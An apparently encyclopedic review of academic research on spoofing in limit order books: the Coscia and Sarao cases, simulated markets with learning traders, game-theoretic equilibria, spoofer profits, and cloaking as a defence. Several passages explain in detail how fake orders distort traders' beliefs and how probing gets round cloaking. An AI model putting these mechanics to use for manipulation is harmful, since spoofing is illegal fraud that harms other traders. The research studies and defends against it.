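# Spoofing and market manipulation by trading agents: research at the University of Michigan's Strategic Reasoning Group

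## Order books, spoofing and the simulated market

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places buy or sell orders, intending to cancel them, and profits from how other traders react. In 2017 Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, published a simulated market in which spoofing works against trading programs that learn from other traders' orders. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Christopher Hoang and later Gu and others joined them in studying how much harm a spoofer does once the other traders have adapted, whether exchanges or traders could make spoofing less effective, and whether a detector could keep up with a manipulator that learns to evade it.

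### How an order book works, and how a spoofer abuses it

Most financial exchanges run a continuous double auction: traders may send in orders at any moment, and the exchange matches each one on arrival if it can. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Orders that find no match wait in the limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, used a small book to show what a spoofer does to it:

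| Side | Price | Units | Units after the spoof order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 | 4 |
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 | 3 |
| Buy | 101.00 | 2 | 202 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 | 18 |

The best ask, the lowest price any seller will accept, is 101.03, and the best bid, the highest price any buyer offers, is 101.01. A trader who bids up to 101.05 for one unit buys it immediately at 101.03, because trades happen at the price of the order that was already waiting. An order to buy at 101.02 matches no sell order, so it waits and becomes the new best bid.

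Suppose a spoofer already holds a few units and wants to sell them at a higher price. It adds an order to buy 200 units at 101.00, which raises the total on the four visible buy levels from 34 units to 234, compared with 47 on the sell side. Traders who read the book expect the price to rise, so they bid higher. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the order for 200. The order carries little risk while it is in the book, since anyone selling a unit or two will trade first with the three units bid at 101.01.

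*USA v. Michael Coscia*, an appeal court opinion by Judge Ripple (2017), describes a real case of spoofing at machine speed. In one round of trading in copper futures, Coscia offered five contracts at 32755, above the market, and placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750 until someone bought his five. He then did the reverse, offering 184 contracts for sale while he bought five back at 32750, and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. His programs repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made him $1.4 million.

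### The law, and the trouble with intent

Congress outlawed spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, defining it as placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition depends on the trader's intent when placing the order. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, issued guidance in May 2013 that read the ban as requiring intent beyond recklessness. Cancelling an order in good faith, as part of a real attempt to trade, is not spoofing. A single order can break the law if the trader had the required intent, though the CFTC considers the market context and the person's pattern of trading when deciding.

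Cancelling an order is very weak evidence of spoofing, because honest traders cancel all the time. Hautsch and Huang (2011), in *Limit order flow, market impact and optimal order sizes*, found that traders on the Nasdaq exchange withdrew most limit orders almost immediately if they did not trade. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, cite a figure from the same line of research: 95% of Nasdaq limit orders were cancelled, with a median life of under a second. The figure is old, but it shows why a rule that flags traders for cancelling often would flag nearly everyone.

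Prosecutors had better evidence against Coscia than they will have against most defendants. The programmer he had hired testified that Coscia wanted software that acted "like a decoy". An exchange official counted 24,814 large orders, of which 0.5% traded, and 6,782 small ones, of which about 52% did. The official said most traders use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

The best-known case is Navinder Singh Sarao's. He traded E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, from London. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, a grand jury indicted him on 22 counts in 2015, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, admitting gains of at least $12.8 million. He also accepted a permanent trading ban and more than $38 million in sanctions in a parallel civil settlement (CFTC,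 2016). He had spent four months in a London jail after his arrest, and the judge added only a year of home detention because Sarao had helped the government find other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao is associated with the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen, but it is doubtful that he had much to do with it. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond. They found that sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, in a pattern that fits Sarao's spoofing, but only at prices far from the best quotes, and imbalances that deep in the book had little or no relation to later prices. They thought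 it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and preferred the regulators' original account, which blamed an unsettled market and one very large automated sale by a mutual fund company. They also granted that nobody can rule out, after the fact, that some algorithms were tracking orders deep in the book. Sarao's later settlement includes an admission that he manipulated the E-mini that day, which does not establish that he caused the crash.

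The dispute is hard to resolve from court records and trading data because measuring a spoofer's effect on prices requires knowing what prices would have been without the spoofer. Wang (2019), in *Studies on the Computational Modeling and Design of Financial Markets*, gives this as the reason for building a simulator, which can run the same day with and without the manipulator.

### The simulated market

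Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, set out the market model, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, an extended article under the same main title, give the fullest account of it. One security trades through a continuous double auction over 10,000 time steps. It has a fundamental value r_t, common to everyone, that moves by the rule

r_t = max(0, κ·r̄ + (1 − κ)·r_(t−1) + u_t)

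where r̄ is the long-run mean, u_t is a random shock drawn afresh from a normal distribution at each step, and κ sets how strongly the value springs back. With κ = 0 the value wanders freely; with κ = 1 each step is an independent draw around the mean. The experiments use r̄ = 100,000 and κ = 0.05, so a shock loses 5% of its remaining effect per step and half of it in about 14 steps.

The investors in this market are background traders, and the 2017 study uses either 28 or 65 of them. Each arrives at random, on average once every 200 steps, or about 50 times in a run. On arrival it withdraws any unfilled order and submits a new one for a single unit, to buy or to sell with equal probability. It also gets a reading of the fundamental r_t with noise n_t added, o_t = r_t + n_t. The study's nine market environments combine three shock variances (10⁵, 5 × 10⁵ and 10⁶) with three levels of noise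 in the readings (10³, 10⁶ and 10⁹).

The simulated spoofer places its large order one tick, the smallest price step, behind the best bid. Other traders' orders are for a single unit, so a seller always trades with somebody else first. The model also lets the spoofer cancel and replace its order before the next trader arrives. Its spoof orders therefore never trade, which no real manipulator could count on. Sarao's orders were deep in the book, so the doubts about the Flash Crash have little bearing on whether this attack works.

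If everyone valued the security identically, there would be little reason to trade, so each trader also has private values. For each trader, the simulator draws 20 numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, one for each step in holdings from 10 units short (owed) to 10 units long (owned). It sorts them from high to low, so each additional unit is worth less to the trader than the one before. A trader with no holdings might add 600 to its valuation of the first unit it buys and 320 to the second, while numbers later in the list are negative.

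What a unit is finally worth depends on r_T, the fundamental at the close, which the trader has to estimate. It blends each new reading with its previous estimate, giving the reading less weight the noisier it is, and then allows for the pull back to the mean:

r̂_t = (1 − (1 − κ)^(T−t))·r̄ + (1 − κ)^(T−t)·r̃_t

Here r̃_t is the trader's estimate of the current fundamental and r̂_t is its forecast for the close. With the published settings, taken literally, the factor (1 − κ)^(T−t) is only 0.6% a hundred steps before the close, and it is even smaller earlier. For nearly the whole run, every trader should therefore forecast a value very close to 100,000, whatever it has observed. This fits poorly with both papers' explanation for some of their results, that traders gain more from the book when their own observations are poor. With these settings, traders would learn from the book mostly what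 others are willing to pay.

### Pricing an order, and keeping score

A zero intelligence (ZI) trader prices its order from its own valuation and a random margin, and learns nothing from the order book. When it buys, with current holdings q, it draws a price evenly from the range

[r̂_t + θ^(q+1) − R_max, r̂_t + θ^(q+1) − R_min]

where θ^(q+1) is its private value for the next unit and R_min and R_max bound the profit it asks for. When it sells, it adds the margin to its valuation instead. Take the trader with a private value of 600, a forecast of 100,000 and a margin between 0 and 500. It bids somewhere from 100,100 to 100,600. Say the draw is 100,200, a requested gain of 400.

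In one refinement, the trader also checks the current quotes. It accepts the best available price if that secures at least a fraction η of the gain it requested. With η = 0.8, the trader above would accept a gain of 320, so it would buy at once from anyone selling at 100,280 or less. The order book never changes the trader's valuation, though a distorted market can still change the prices at which it trades.

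The alternative is heuristic belief learning (HBL), in which a trader uses recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain.

Surplus, one of two measures used to evaluate outcomes, is a trader's cash from trading plus the final value of what it holds. When one unit trades at price p, the buyer gains r_T − p + θ_buyer and the seller gains p − r_T − θ_seller. These gains sum to θ_buyer − θ_seller because the price and the fundamental cancel, so a trade creates value only by moving a unit to someone who values it more. A false price shifts money between buyer and seller. It lowers the background traders' total surplus only when it causes inefficient trades, prevents efficient ones, or lets a manipulator take some of the money. The maximum total surplus averages 18,389 with 28 traders and 43,526 with 65.

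Price discovery, the second measure, is how closely trade prices track the estimated fundamental value. The studies compute it as a root-mean-squared deviation, the square root of the average squared gap between price and estimate. A lower deviation means better price discovery.

### Letting the traders choose

The 2017 study lets traders choose among eleven strategies, seven versions of ZI and four of HBL, and looks for an equilibrium, which is a mix of strategies from which no single trader would gain by switching. Simply assigning HBL to the traders and showing that fake orders fool them would prove little, because a spoofer can fool only traders who have reason to read the order book, and real traders would stop reading it if they gained nothing from it.

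Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) finds such mixes by simulation. Wang and Wellman ran each strategy profile, which assigns a strategy to every trader, 20,000 times, with new shocks, arrivals and private values each time. They used the average surplus that each strategy earned as its payoff in a game. The search begins with profiles in which everyone plays the same strategy, then tests the switches open to a single trader. If a switch raises that trader's payoff, the researchers add the new strategy to the set under study, simulate the remaining combinations within the set and compute its equilibrium. They then test this candidate equilibrium by letting one trader deviate to each strategy outside the set. If any deviation raises that trader's payoff, they expand the set and repeat the process. Otherwise, the candidate is confirmed. The search ends when at least one candidate has been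 confirmed and all others have been refuted.

The full game has too many profiles to simulate them all. The traders are interchangeable, so only the number using each strategy matters, but 28 traders and eleven strategies still allow more than 470 million profiles. Deviation-preserving reduction shrinks the game to four players, which leaves 1,001. For example, to find the payoff to a player who chooses HBL while the other three choose HBL, ZI and ZI, the researchers simulate the full market with one HBL trader, whose payoff they record, and divide the other 27 into three blocks of nine, one for each opponent. That makes ten HBL traders and eighteen ZI traders. They reduce the 65-trader market to five players in the same way, with blocks of sixteen. A trader who considers switching strategies is still one of 28, as in the full market, rather than a quarter of the market. The method loses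 detail about uneven splits among the other traders, and it works well only if payoffs change smoothly as the split changes.

An equilibrium found this way is provisional. Sampling error and the reduction both make it less accurate, but Wang and Wellman name the restricted set of strategies as the most important limit, because a strategy outside the eleven might beat them all. Since traders can choose strategies that ignore the order book, the experiments must first test, without a spoofer, whether traders would choose to use the book at all.

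## The 2017 spoofing experiments and a 2024 retest

Spoofing works by distorting an HBL trader's estimate of how likely a seller is to accept each bid, so its effect depends on how the trader calculates that estimate.

### How an HBL trader reads the book

For a buyer considering a price P, the estimated chance of a trade is

f(P) = (TBL + AL) / (TBL + AL + RBG)

TBL is the number of recent bids at P or less that traded. AL is the number of recent asks, or offers to sell, at P or less, whether or not they traded. RBG is the number of recent bids at P or more that sellers rejected. A bid at P would probably have traded if a lower bid did, and sellers would probably have rejected it if they rejected a higher one. "Recent" means within the last L trades, and the four HBL strategies in the experiments differ only in L, which is 2, 3, 5 or 8. The trader multiplies f(P) by what it would gain from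 buying at P, and bids the price with the highest product.

Orders can wait in the book, so an unfilled bid has not necessarily been rejected. Wang and colleagues therefore give each order a grace period of 200 time steps, the average gap between one trader's visits to the market. A bid that goes unfilled for longer than that counts as one rejection. A bid that has waited only 50 steps, or that its owner cancelled after 50, counts as a quarter of a rejection.

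In an invented example, a buyer values a unit at 110 and is choosing between bids of 99 and 101. For 99, six recent orders count in favour and two against, so f(99) = 6/8 and the expected gain is 11 × 6/8 = 8.25. For 101, seven count in favour and one against, so f(101) = 7/8 and the expected gain is 9 × 7/8 = 7.88. The buyer therefore bids 99. If a spoofer posts fake bids at 99 that count as 20 rejections, f(99) falls to 6/28 and the expected gain there falls to 2.36. f(101) doesn't change, because a failed bid at 99 is no evidence that 101 would fail, so the buyer bids 101 instead.

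If each unit counts separately, a fake bid for 200 units builds up twenty rejections after only 20 steps in the book, a tenth of the grace period. In a market of 28 traders, about three arrive in that time.

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism. (This is Yongzhao Wang, not Xintong Wang; Wellman is the only author of both studies.) In this account, the large fake bid inflates RBG and pushes f(P) towards zero for bids below it, so HBL buyers bid higher and earn less. The 2017 paper implied the reverse when it suggested that giving more weight to recently cancelled spoof orders might protect HBL traders, because this would increase the rejection count and so undermine the false belief. For a buyer, the formula supports the 2024 account.

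The order book never enters an HBL trader's valuation, although Wang and colleagues write that misled traders think the security is worth more. The buyer in the example still values the unit at 110, but pays more because it mistakenly expects a lower bid to fail. Sellers use a mirror-image formula, in which fake bids at 99 raise the estimated chance of a sale at 99 but don't change it at 101. That gives a seller no reason to ask for more, so the upward pressure on prices should come mostly from buyers.

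### Do traders use the book when nobody is spoofing?

The 2021 article, which supersedes the 2017 paper, covers 18 markets, nine with 28 traders and nine with 65. Wang and colleagues found an equilibrium that includes HBL in 16 of these markets when no spoofer was present. The exceptions were two 28-trader markets with large shocks to the fundamental value and low or medium noise in traders' observations of it. HBL was most popular where that noise was high, with at least 86% of traders using it in every such market.

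Having HBL available generally raised total surplus and brought prices closer to the estimated fundamental value. The size of the gain in surplus depends heavily on which equilibrium without HBL is used for comparison. In the 65-trader market with small shocks and low noise, equilibria with HBL produced a surplus of about 43,000 to 43,200. Without HBL, the researchers found two equilibria. In one, ZI traders asked for margins between 0 and 500, and surplus was 42,938. In the other, they asked for at least 250, which presumably prevented many worthwhile trades, and surplus was only 40,779. Learning from the order book therefore raised surplus by either under 1% or more than 5%. In two of the 65-trader markets with high noise, ZI traders on their own did slightly better than a mixture with HBL.

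### What the spoofer does to them

From step 1,000 until the close, the basic spoofer keeps its fake bid one tick below the best bid, moving it instantly whenever the best bid changes. The bid is for 200 units, far more than the book usually holds, which is an average of 12 units on each side in markets with 28 traders and 30 in markets with 65.

To measure the effect of spoofing, Wang and colleagues simulated each equilibrium that included HBL, 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without. Each pair of runs had the same arrivals, private values and fundamental values, and traders kept the same strategies, so any difference within a pair came from the fake orders.

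Prices rose in every environment, and rose more with 28 traders than with 65, perhaps because a thin order book holds less genuine information to offset the fake orders. The distortion tended to grow in markets where HBL traders outnumbered ZI traders, since each HBL trader's higher bid became evidence for the next. ZI traders partly corrected the distortion where they were the majority. The rise was small, within about 40 ticks on a price near 100,000 in the 28-trader markets of the 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues. Even so, it made price discovery significantly worse.

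The distortion also levelled off or shrank later in the run. Wang and colleagues attributed this to mean reversion and to traders having more observations of the fundamental by then. But with the published settings, a trader's forecast barely moves from 100,000 until the last hundred steps or so, so extra observations can't explain any fading before that point.

The harm fell on the traders who used the book:

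| Average change in total surplus when the spoofer is present | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| All HBL traders together | −184 | −238 |
| All ZI traders together | +19 | +40 |
| Net | −165 | −198 |

ZI traders gained because they could sell to HBL traders who were bidding too much. The spoofer in these runs never trades, so none of the net loss went to it. The loss came from units that ended up with the wrong traders or were never traded, and it was about 0.9% of the maximum possible surplus with 28 traders and 0.5% with 65.

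### What the spoofer earns

A spoofer that never trades makes no profit, so Wang and colleagues built an exploiter that also buys and sells. It buys one unit when there is an offer below 100,000, the long-run mean of the fundamental value. It then waits 1,000 steps, with or without spoofing in the meantime, and sells when there is a bid above 100,000. This makes money even without spoofing, because prices swing around the mean that the exploiter uses as its threshold.

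With 28 traders, the exploiter earned an average of 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without. With 65 traders, it earned 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without. The increase was statistically significant in every environment, but it never exceeded 11.5 and averaged just over 4. The 2017 paper reports the same profits to the decimal, so the later article doesn't count as a replication.

The exploiter's gain of 4 is tiny compared with the net loss of 165 or 198 to everyone else. The comparison is rough because the exploiter spoofs for about 1,000 steps to sell a single unit, while the losses come from runs with 9,000 steps of spoofing. An exploiter with more units to sell could earn more from the same fake orders. But on these numbers, even a small expected penalty would make spoofing unprofitable for this exploiter, and a regulator who judged the damage by the manipulator's profits would badly underestimate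 it.

### When traders can change strategy

If spoofing hurts HBL traders, they might stop using the order book. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching for equilibria again with the spoofer always present. The table gives the percentage of traders using HBL in each equilibrium they found.

| Shocks | Noise | 28 traders, no spoofer | 28 traders, spoofer | 65 traders, no spoofer | 65 traders, spoofer |
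|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 88, 98 | 78 | 71, 73, 95 | 70, 70 |
| Low | Medium | 100 | 91 | 79, 83 | 80 |
| Low | High | 100 | 87 | 94 | 74, 80 |
| Medium | Low | 0, 58 | 0 | 57 | 41, 50 |
| Medium | Medium | 0, 43, 62 | 0, 24, 34 | 56, 56 | 52 |
| Medium | High | 100 | 81 | 86 | 75, 76 |
| High | Low | 0, 0 | 0 | 37 | 0, 29 |
| High | Medium | 0 | 0 | 32, 37 | 0 |
| High | High | 87 | 97 | 89 | 71 |

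HBL's share usually fell, but it remained in at least one equilibrium in 14 of the 18 markets, compared with 16 before. It disappeared from the 28-trader market with medium shocks and low noise, which already had an equilibrium without it, and from the 65-trader market with high shocks and medium noise. In one market its share rose from 87% to 97%. In most of these markets, using an order book that contained fake orders was still better than ignoring it, so the researchers conclude that traders' adaptation will not eliminate spoofing.

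Where traders kept using HBL, total surplus usually fell by around 1% or less. The big losses came where they stopped using information from the order book. In the 65-trader market with high shocks and medium noise, surplus dropped by about 5%, from 42,144–42,383 to 40,091, because everyone switched to ZI strategies that demand a margin of at least 250. That is roughly ten times the average net loss in the paired runs. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the search can miss equilibria, and the same market without a spoofer might also have a low-surplus equilibrium that nobody found.

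These equilibria are provisional, like any found with EGTA. The spoofer follows a fixed rule and never stops, rather than choosing a strategy as a player in the game would. The results therefore show how traders respond to constant spoofing, but not whether anyone would find spoofing worthwhile.

### A better spoofer, and a market maker

Gu and colleagues used the model again in 2024 to study how liquidity, the ease of trading quickly at low cost, changes what a spoofer can do. They added a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell. It arrives about every 29 steps and places eight one-unit bids at different prices below its forecast of the final value and eight one-unit asks at different prices above it. A narrow spread between the bids and asks and small gaps between the prices on each side make the market more liquid.

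The 24 background traders, 12 using ZI and 12 using HBL, cannot change strategy and observe the fundamental value without noise. The spoofer no longer reacts instantly. It arrives about every 50 steps, so another trader may trade with its fake bid before the spoofer can move it. On each visit, it places the usual 200-unit bid one tick below the best bid, along with a real order to sell one unit.

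The experiments compare three ways of pricing that sell order. The baseline spoofer prices it one tick above its forecast of the final value. The tuned spoofer adds a fixed markup, which the researchers chose separately for each market by trying values up to 200 ticks. The third spoofer learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward. It picks a new markup on each visit, using inputs such as the current quotes, the time left and the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

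All three spoofers made money in every market, averaged over 40,000 runs. The tuned and learned spoofers earned much more than the baseline, especially in illiquid markets, where their profits were highest. The baseline came reasonably close to them only in liquid markets. Gu and colleagues present the baseline as the spoofer from the earlier work, but the 2017 exploiter bought a unit before selling it, while the baseline keeps selling units at almost no markup, so its poor results are weak evidence about the original.

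The table shows the tuned spoofer's best markup in each market and how much more it earned by arriving every 50 steps instead of about every 167.

| Market maker's spread | Gap between rungs | Best markup | Extra profit from arriving faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 16 | 50 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 20.6% |
| 64 | 10 | 40 | 32.7% |
| 64 | 50 | 80 | 21.1% |
| 64 | 100 | 110 | 16.4% |
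| 256 | 10 | 100 | 14.2% |
| 256 | 50 | 110 | 18.7% |
| 256 | 100 | 140 | 12.6% |

Gu and colleagues suggest that the spoofer switches between two ways of trading at some threshold of liquidity. In liquid markets it sells often for a small profit each time, much like an ordinary trader, while in illiquid ones it sells less often, at prices it has pushed up further. Their main evidence for a switch is that the spoofer sold about 1.5 more units per run in the three markets with the lowest markups. But the markups rise fairly steadily, from 10 through 40, 80 and 100 to 140, which looks more like a gradual change than a switch.

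Speed matters most in liquid markets because profits there depend on making many sales. A slow spoofer also had more of its fake bids filled, particularly in illiquid markets, where the market maker's bids are too low to protect them from being filled, though the difference was at most about half a unit per run. By assuming instant reactions, the 2017 model therefore overstated the spoofer's profits, but spoofers that arrived only every 50 steps still made money.

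The market maker protects HBL traders in two ways. Its asks near the fundamental value add to AL, the count of offers to sell, which offsets some of the fake rejections and makes lower bids look worthwhile again. It also competes with the spoofer for buyers, so the spoofer has to lower its asking price. The baseline spoofer's low-priced sell orders affected beliefs in the same way, and the effect was so strong that prices fell when it entered. HBL traders gained from the baseline spoofer's presence in most markets. They lost against the tuned and learned spoofers, by up to about 20 each, with the worst losses in illiquid markets. ZI traders gained in every market, as they had in the earlier experiments.

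These results suggest that the profit of 4 in the earlier experiments was particular to one clumsy exploiter, but they don't show how much profit comes from spoofing itself, because the experiments include no trader that places the same sell orders without the fake bids. In 2017, a comparison with such a trader showed that about 98% of the exploiter's profit in the 28-trader markets did not come from spoofing. The study also doesn't show whether the 12 HBL traders would stop using the order book when facing a more capable spoofer, because their strategy is fixed.

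The finding that thin markets are easier to spoof is consistent with the larger price rises in the 28-trader markets of 2017. Other models give different results on liquidity. Gu and colleagues cite work by Martínez-Miranda and others (2016) in which liquidity helps the spoofer because trades happen faster. In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) predict that spoofing is most common at intermediate liquidity. Their prediction is about how often traders would choose to spoof, whereas Gu's simulations put a spoofer in every market and measure what it earns, so both could be right.

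The limited evidence from real markets suggests that spoofers favour illiquid securities. Lee and others (2013), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that spoofers on the Korea Exchange usually targeted volatile shares in smaller companies. In June 2026 a fund founder pleaded guilty in California to a fraud involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that he had manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, which are US-traded certificates for foreign shares. However, spoofing may also be easier to spot in securities that few people trade.

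## Hiding part of the book and hardening the traders, 2018 to 2021

Traders in the simulations kept using the order book even when it contained fake orders, so Wang and colleagues looked for ways to make spoofing less effective without having to prove anyone's intent. In 2018 they proposed that exchanges hide the best prices in the book. In 2020 they considered how traders might reduce the effect of spoofing themselves, either by using the book more selectively or by adjusting the prices they chose based on it.

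### Charging for cancellations

An older idea was to charge traders for cancelling orders, since a spoofer has to cancel nearly everything it places. Prewit (2012) and Biais and Woolley (2012), both cited in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, argued for such fees. The usual objection is that fees would drive out market makers, who have honest reasons to cancel constantly. If they leave an old quote in place after news arrives, somebody else will trade against it at their expense. *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, a review for the UK government, raises a similar problem with rules that keep orders in the book for a minimum time or limit the number of orders per trade. Both rules reduce cancellations, but they also reduce the number of passive orders, which wait in the book for others to trade with.

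*High frequency trading and regulatory policies*, from the French economics institute OFCE, describes simulations in which cancellation fees and minimum resting times made prices less volatile and flash crashes rarer. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Leal and Napoletano (2019) suggesting that fees may also slow a market's recovery after a crash.

A fee may also miss the spoofers. Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchange Fee Structure May Save HFT From Regulatory Claws* that the Oslo stock exchange would charge members who sent more than 70 orders for each trade, counting mainly orders cancelled or changed within a second. According to the exchange official's figures at Coscia's trial, he sent about 31,600 orders, of which roughly 3,650 traded. That is fewer than nine orders per trade, so the Oslo fee would not have applied to him, and a threshold low enough to charge him would presumably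 charge many market makers too.

### How cloaking works

Under cloaking, the exchange still matches orders against the full book and publishes every trade immediately, but it hides the K best price levels on each side. K = 0 is an ordinary market, K = 1 hides the best bid and ask, and an infinite K hides the whole book. The researchers kept K constant through the day because outsiders would find it harder to check that an exchange was being honest if it hid levels at random.

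Suppose the bids in a book are at 101.01, 101.00 and 100.99. With K = 1, traders see 101.00 as the highest bid. The simulated spoofer places its large order one tick behind the best bid it can see, so the order goes in at 100.99 instead of 101.00. If it bid 101.01 or more, the exchange would hide the fake order as well.

This weakens the attack because a fake bid further down the book has less effect on an HBL trader's estimates for the prices where trades happen. Cloaking should also make spoofing riskier, since the spoofer can no longer see how many orders stand between its fake bid and the next seller. But the main experiments don't capture that risk, because the spoofer in them still reacts instantly and never has a fake order filled.

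Honest traders lose information too. An HBL trader never sees an order that stays hidden the whole time it is in the book, and it sees others only after better offers have pushed them into view. Some ZI traders check the current quotes before placing an order, and under cloaking the quotes they see are worse than the real ones. The researchers therefore added ZI strategies in which a trader accepts 40% of the gain it first sought.

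### What happened when the exploiter could choose

The experiments used 64 background traders and one exploiter, with K set to 0, 1, 2 or 4. They covered three of the nine earlier environments: low shocks with high noise, medium shocks with medium noise, and high shocks with low noise. This exploiter trades more than the 2017 version, which bought a single unit. It buys every unit on offer below 100,000 in the first 1,000 steps, spoofs or waits for another 1,000, and then sells to anyone bidding above 100,000. If it spoofs, it keeps spoofing until it has sold everything or the market closes.

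Without spoofing, hiding one level hardly changed the share of traders using HBL. In the medium-shock market, hiding four levels cut that share from 67% to 47% or 1%, depending on the equilibrium. In the high-shock market, it cut the share to zero. In paired runs with and without fake orders, cloaking greatly reduced both the rise in prices and the exploiter's profit from spoofing.

The researchers then searched for equilibria in which the exploiter decided whether to spoof and the background traders chose their strategies in response. Where they found several equilibria, the table lists them in the same order in each column. The surplus figures are totals for the background traders, using the midpoint of the published 95% interval.

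| Shocks, noise | K | Traders using HBL (%) | Chance of spoofing (%) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high | 0 | 95 | 100 | 41,793 |
| Low, high | 1 | 98 | 0 | 41,948 |
| Low, high | 2 | 99.7 | 0 | 41,894 |
| Low, high | 4 | 90; 89 | 8; 0 | 41,664; 41,672 |
| Medium, medium | 0 | 65; 66 | 100; 100 | 41,777; 41,753 |
| Medium, medium | 1 | 67; 60; 68; 72 | 0; 0; 0; 71 | 42,033; 41,978; 41,934; 41,890 |
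| Medium, medium | 2 | 54 | 90 | 41,823 |
| Medium, medium | 4 | 48; 1 | 62; 0 | 41,769; 38,917 |
| High, low | 0 | 69 | 100 | 41,710 |
| High, low | 1 | 66; 48 | 0; 100 | 41,593; 41,192 |
| High, low | 2 | 28 | 100 | 41,211 |
| High, low | 4 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 39,680; 39,681 |

When the whole book was visible, the exploiter always spoofed. Hiding one level eliminated spoofing in the low-shock market, but each of the other two markets also had an equilibrium in which the exploiter spoofed all or most of the time. Hiding more levels did not reliably reduce spoofing. In the medium-shock market, the exploiter spoofed 90% of the time with K = 2. Spoofing disappeared in an equilibrium with K = 4, but only because almost nobody was still using the book. The background traders lost about 7% of their surplus in that equilibrium, far more than they had lost to spoofing.

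### Is cloaking worth its cost?

Cloaking succeeded most clearly in the low-shock market. With a full book and no spoofing, the background traders' surplus was about 42,225. Spoofing reduced it by 432, to 41,793. Hiding one level stopped the spoofing, but surplus rose only to 41,948, which is 277 below the original level, because the traders had less information. Cloaking thus recovered about 155 of the 432 lost, or less than 0.4% of their surplus.

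The 95% intervals for the last two figures, 41,693 to 41,893 and 41,848 to 42,048, overlap slightly. If the two sets of runs were independent, the gain from cloaking could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 296.

Nearly all of that gain was money moved back to the traders from the exploiter, and cloaking did very little to make trading in this market more efficient. Total surplus, which includes the exploiter's profit, was about 42,621 with a full book and no spoofing, 42,316 with spoofing and 42,325 with K = 1. Cloaking therefore recovered only 9 of the 305 lost to spoofing. An exchange might reasonably ignore a manipulator's profits, as the researchers did when they judged cloaking by the background traders' surplus.

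The exchange would also bear the loss from hiding information on days when nobody was spoofing. Using the midpoints above, cloaking breaks even only if spoofing would otherwise be present about 64% of the time (277 divided by 432). This figure is rough because it assumes that traders adapt fully to each situation, but the case for cloaking appears to depend heavily on how common spoofing is.

The results are better with medium shocks. In the three equilibria where K = 1 stopped the spoofing, the background traders recovered between half and about five-sixths of what they had lost.

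In the high-shock market, cloaking backfired. The researchers' explanation is that orders go out of date quickly when the fundamental value moves sharply, so a hidden order may be useless or misleading by the time it becomes visible. That is plausible in general, but hard to reconcile with forecasts that barely move until near the close. The high-shock market also had the least noisy observations, so the experiments can't separate the effect of large shocks from the effect of traders needing the book less.

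The table also suggests a simpler reason, which is that spoofing barely reduced surplus in the high-shock market, so cloaking could hardly have gained much there. Surplus was between 41,700 and 41,869 without spoofing, depending on the equilibrium, and 41,710 with it. The loss from hiding one level is not certain either, because in the equilibrium where spoofing stopped, the interval for surplus overlaps heavily with the one for a full book. Surplus was clearly lower in the other K = 1 equilibrium and at both larger values of K.

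The case against cancellation fees was that they would drive market makers out. The experiments don't show whether hiding the best prices would do the same, because none of these markets included a market maker.

### Spoofers that look for the hidden prices

A spoofer might get around cloaking by probing, which means placing small bids above the best visible price to try to bring a hidden bid into view. It can then place its large order closer to the real best bid. But a seller may accept one of the small bids, leaving the spoofer with units it didn't want.

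The researchers tested probing in ten of the equilibria from the low-shock and medium-shock markets. In each, some version of probing earned the exploiter significantly more than its equilibrium payoff. Profiting usually took several attempts per time step, and the profit varied erratically with small changes in how the spoofer probed. More aggressive versions, which tried to expose several hidden levels at once, lost their advantage because other traders kept filling the probing orders.

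*A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* concludes that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains, but the results support only a weaker claim. The payoffs already include the risk of unwanted trades, and the best probing strategies were still profitable. Only something outside the model would deter such a spoofer, such as the technical difficulty of sending so many orders or a higher chance of getting caught. Both are realistic, but the researchers didn't quantify either. The background traders also kept their old strategies during the test, so it doesn't show how much a prober would earn once they had adapted. The 2018 paper says that spoofers cannot "easily" circumvent cloaking. The conclusion of the 2021 article omits "easily", but the evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim.

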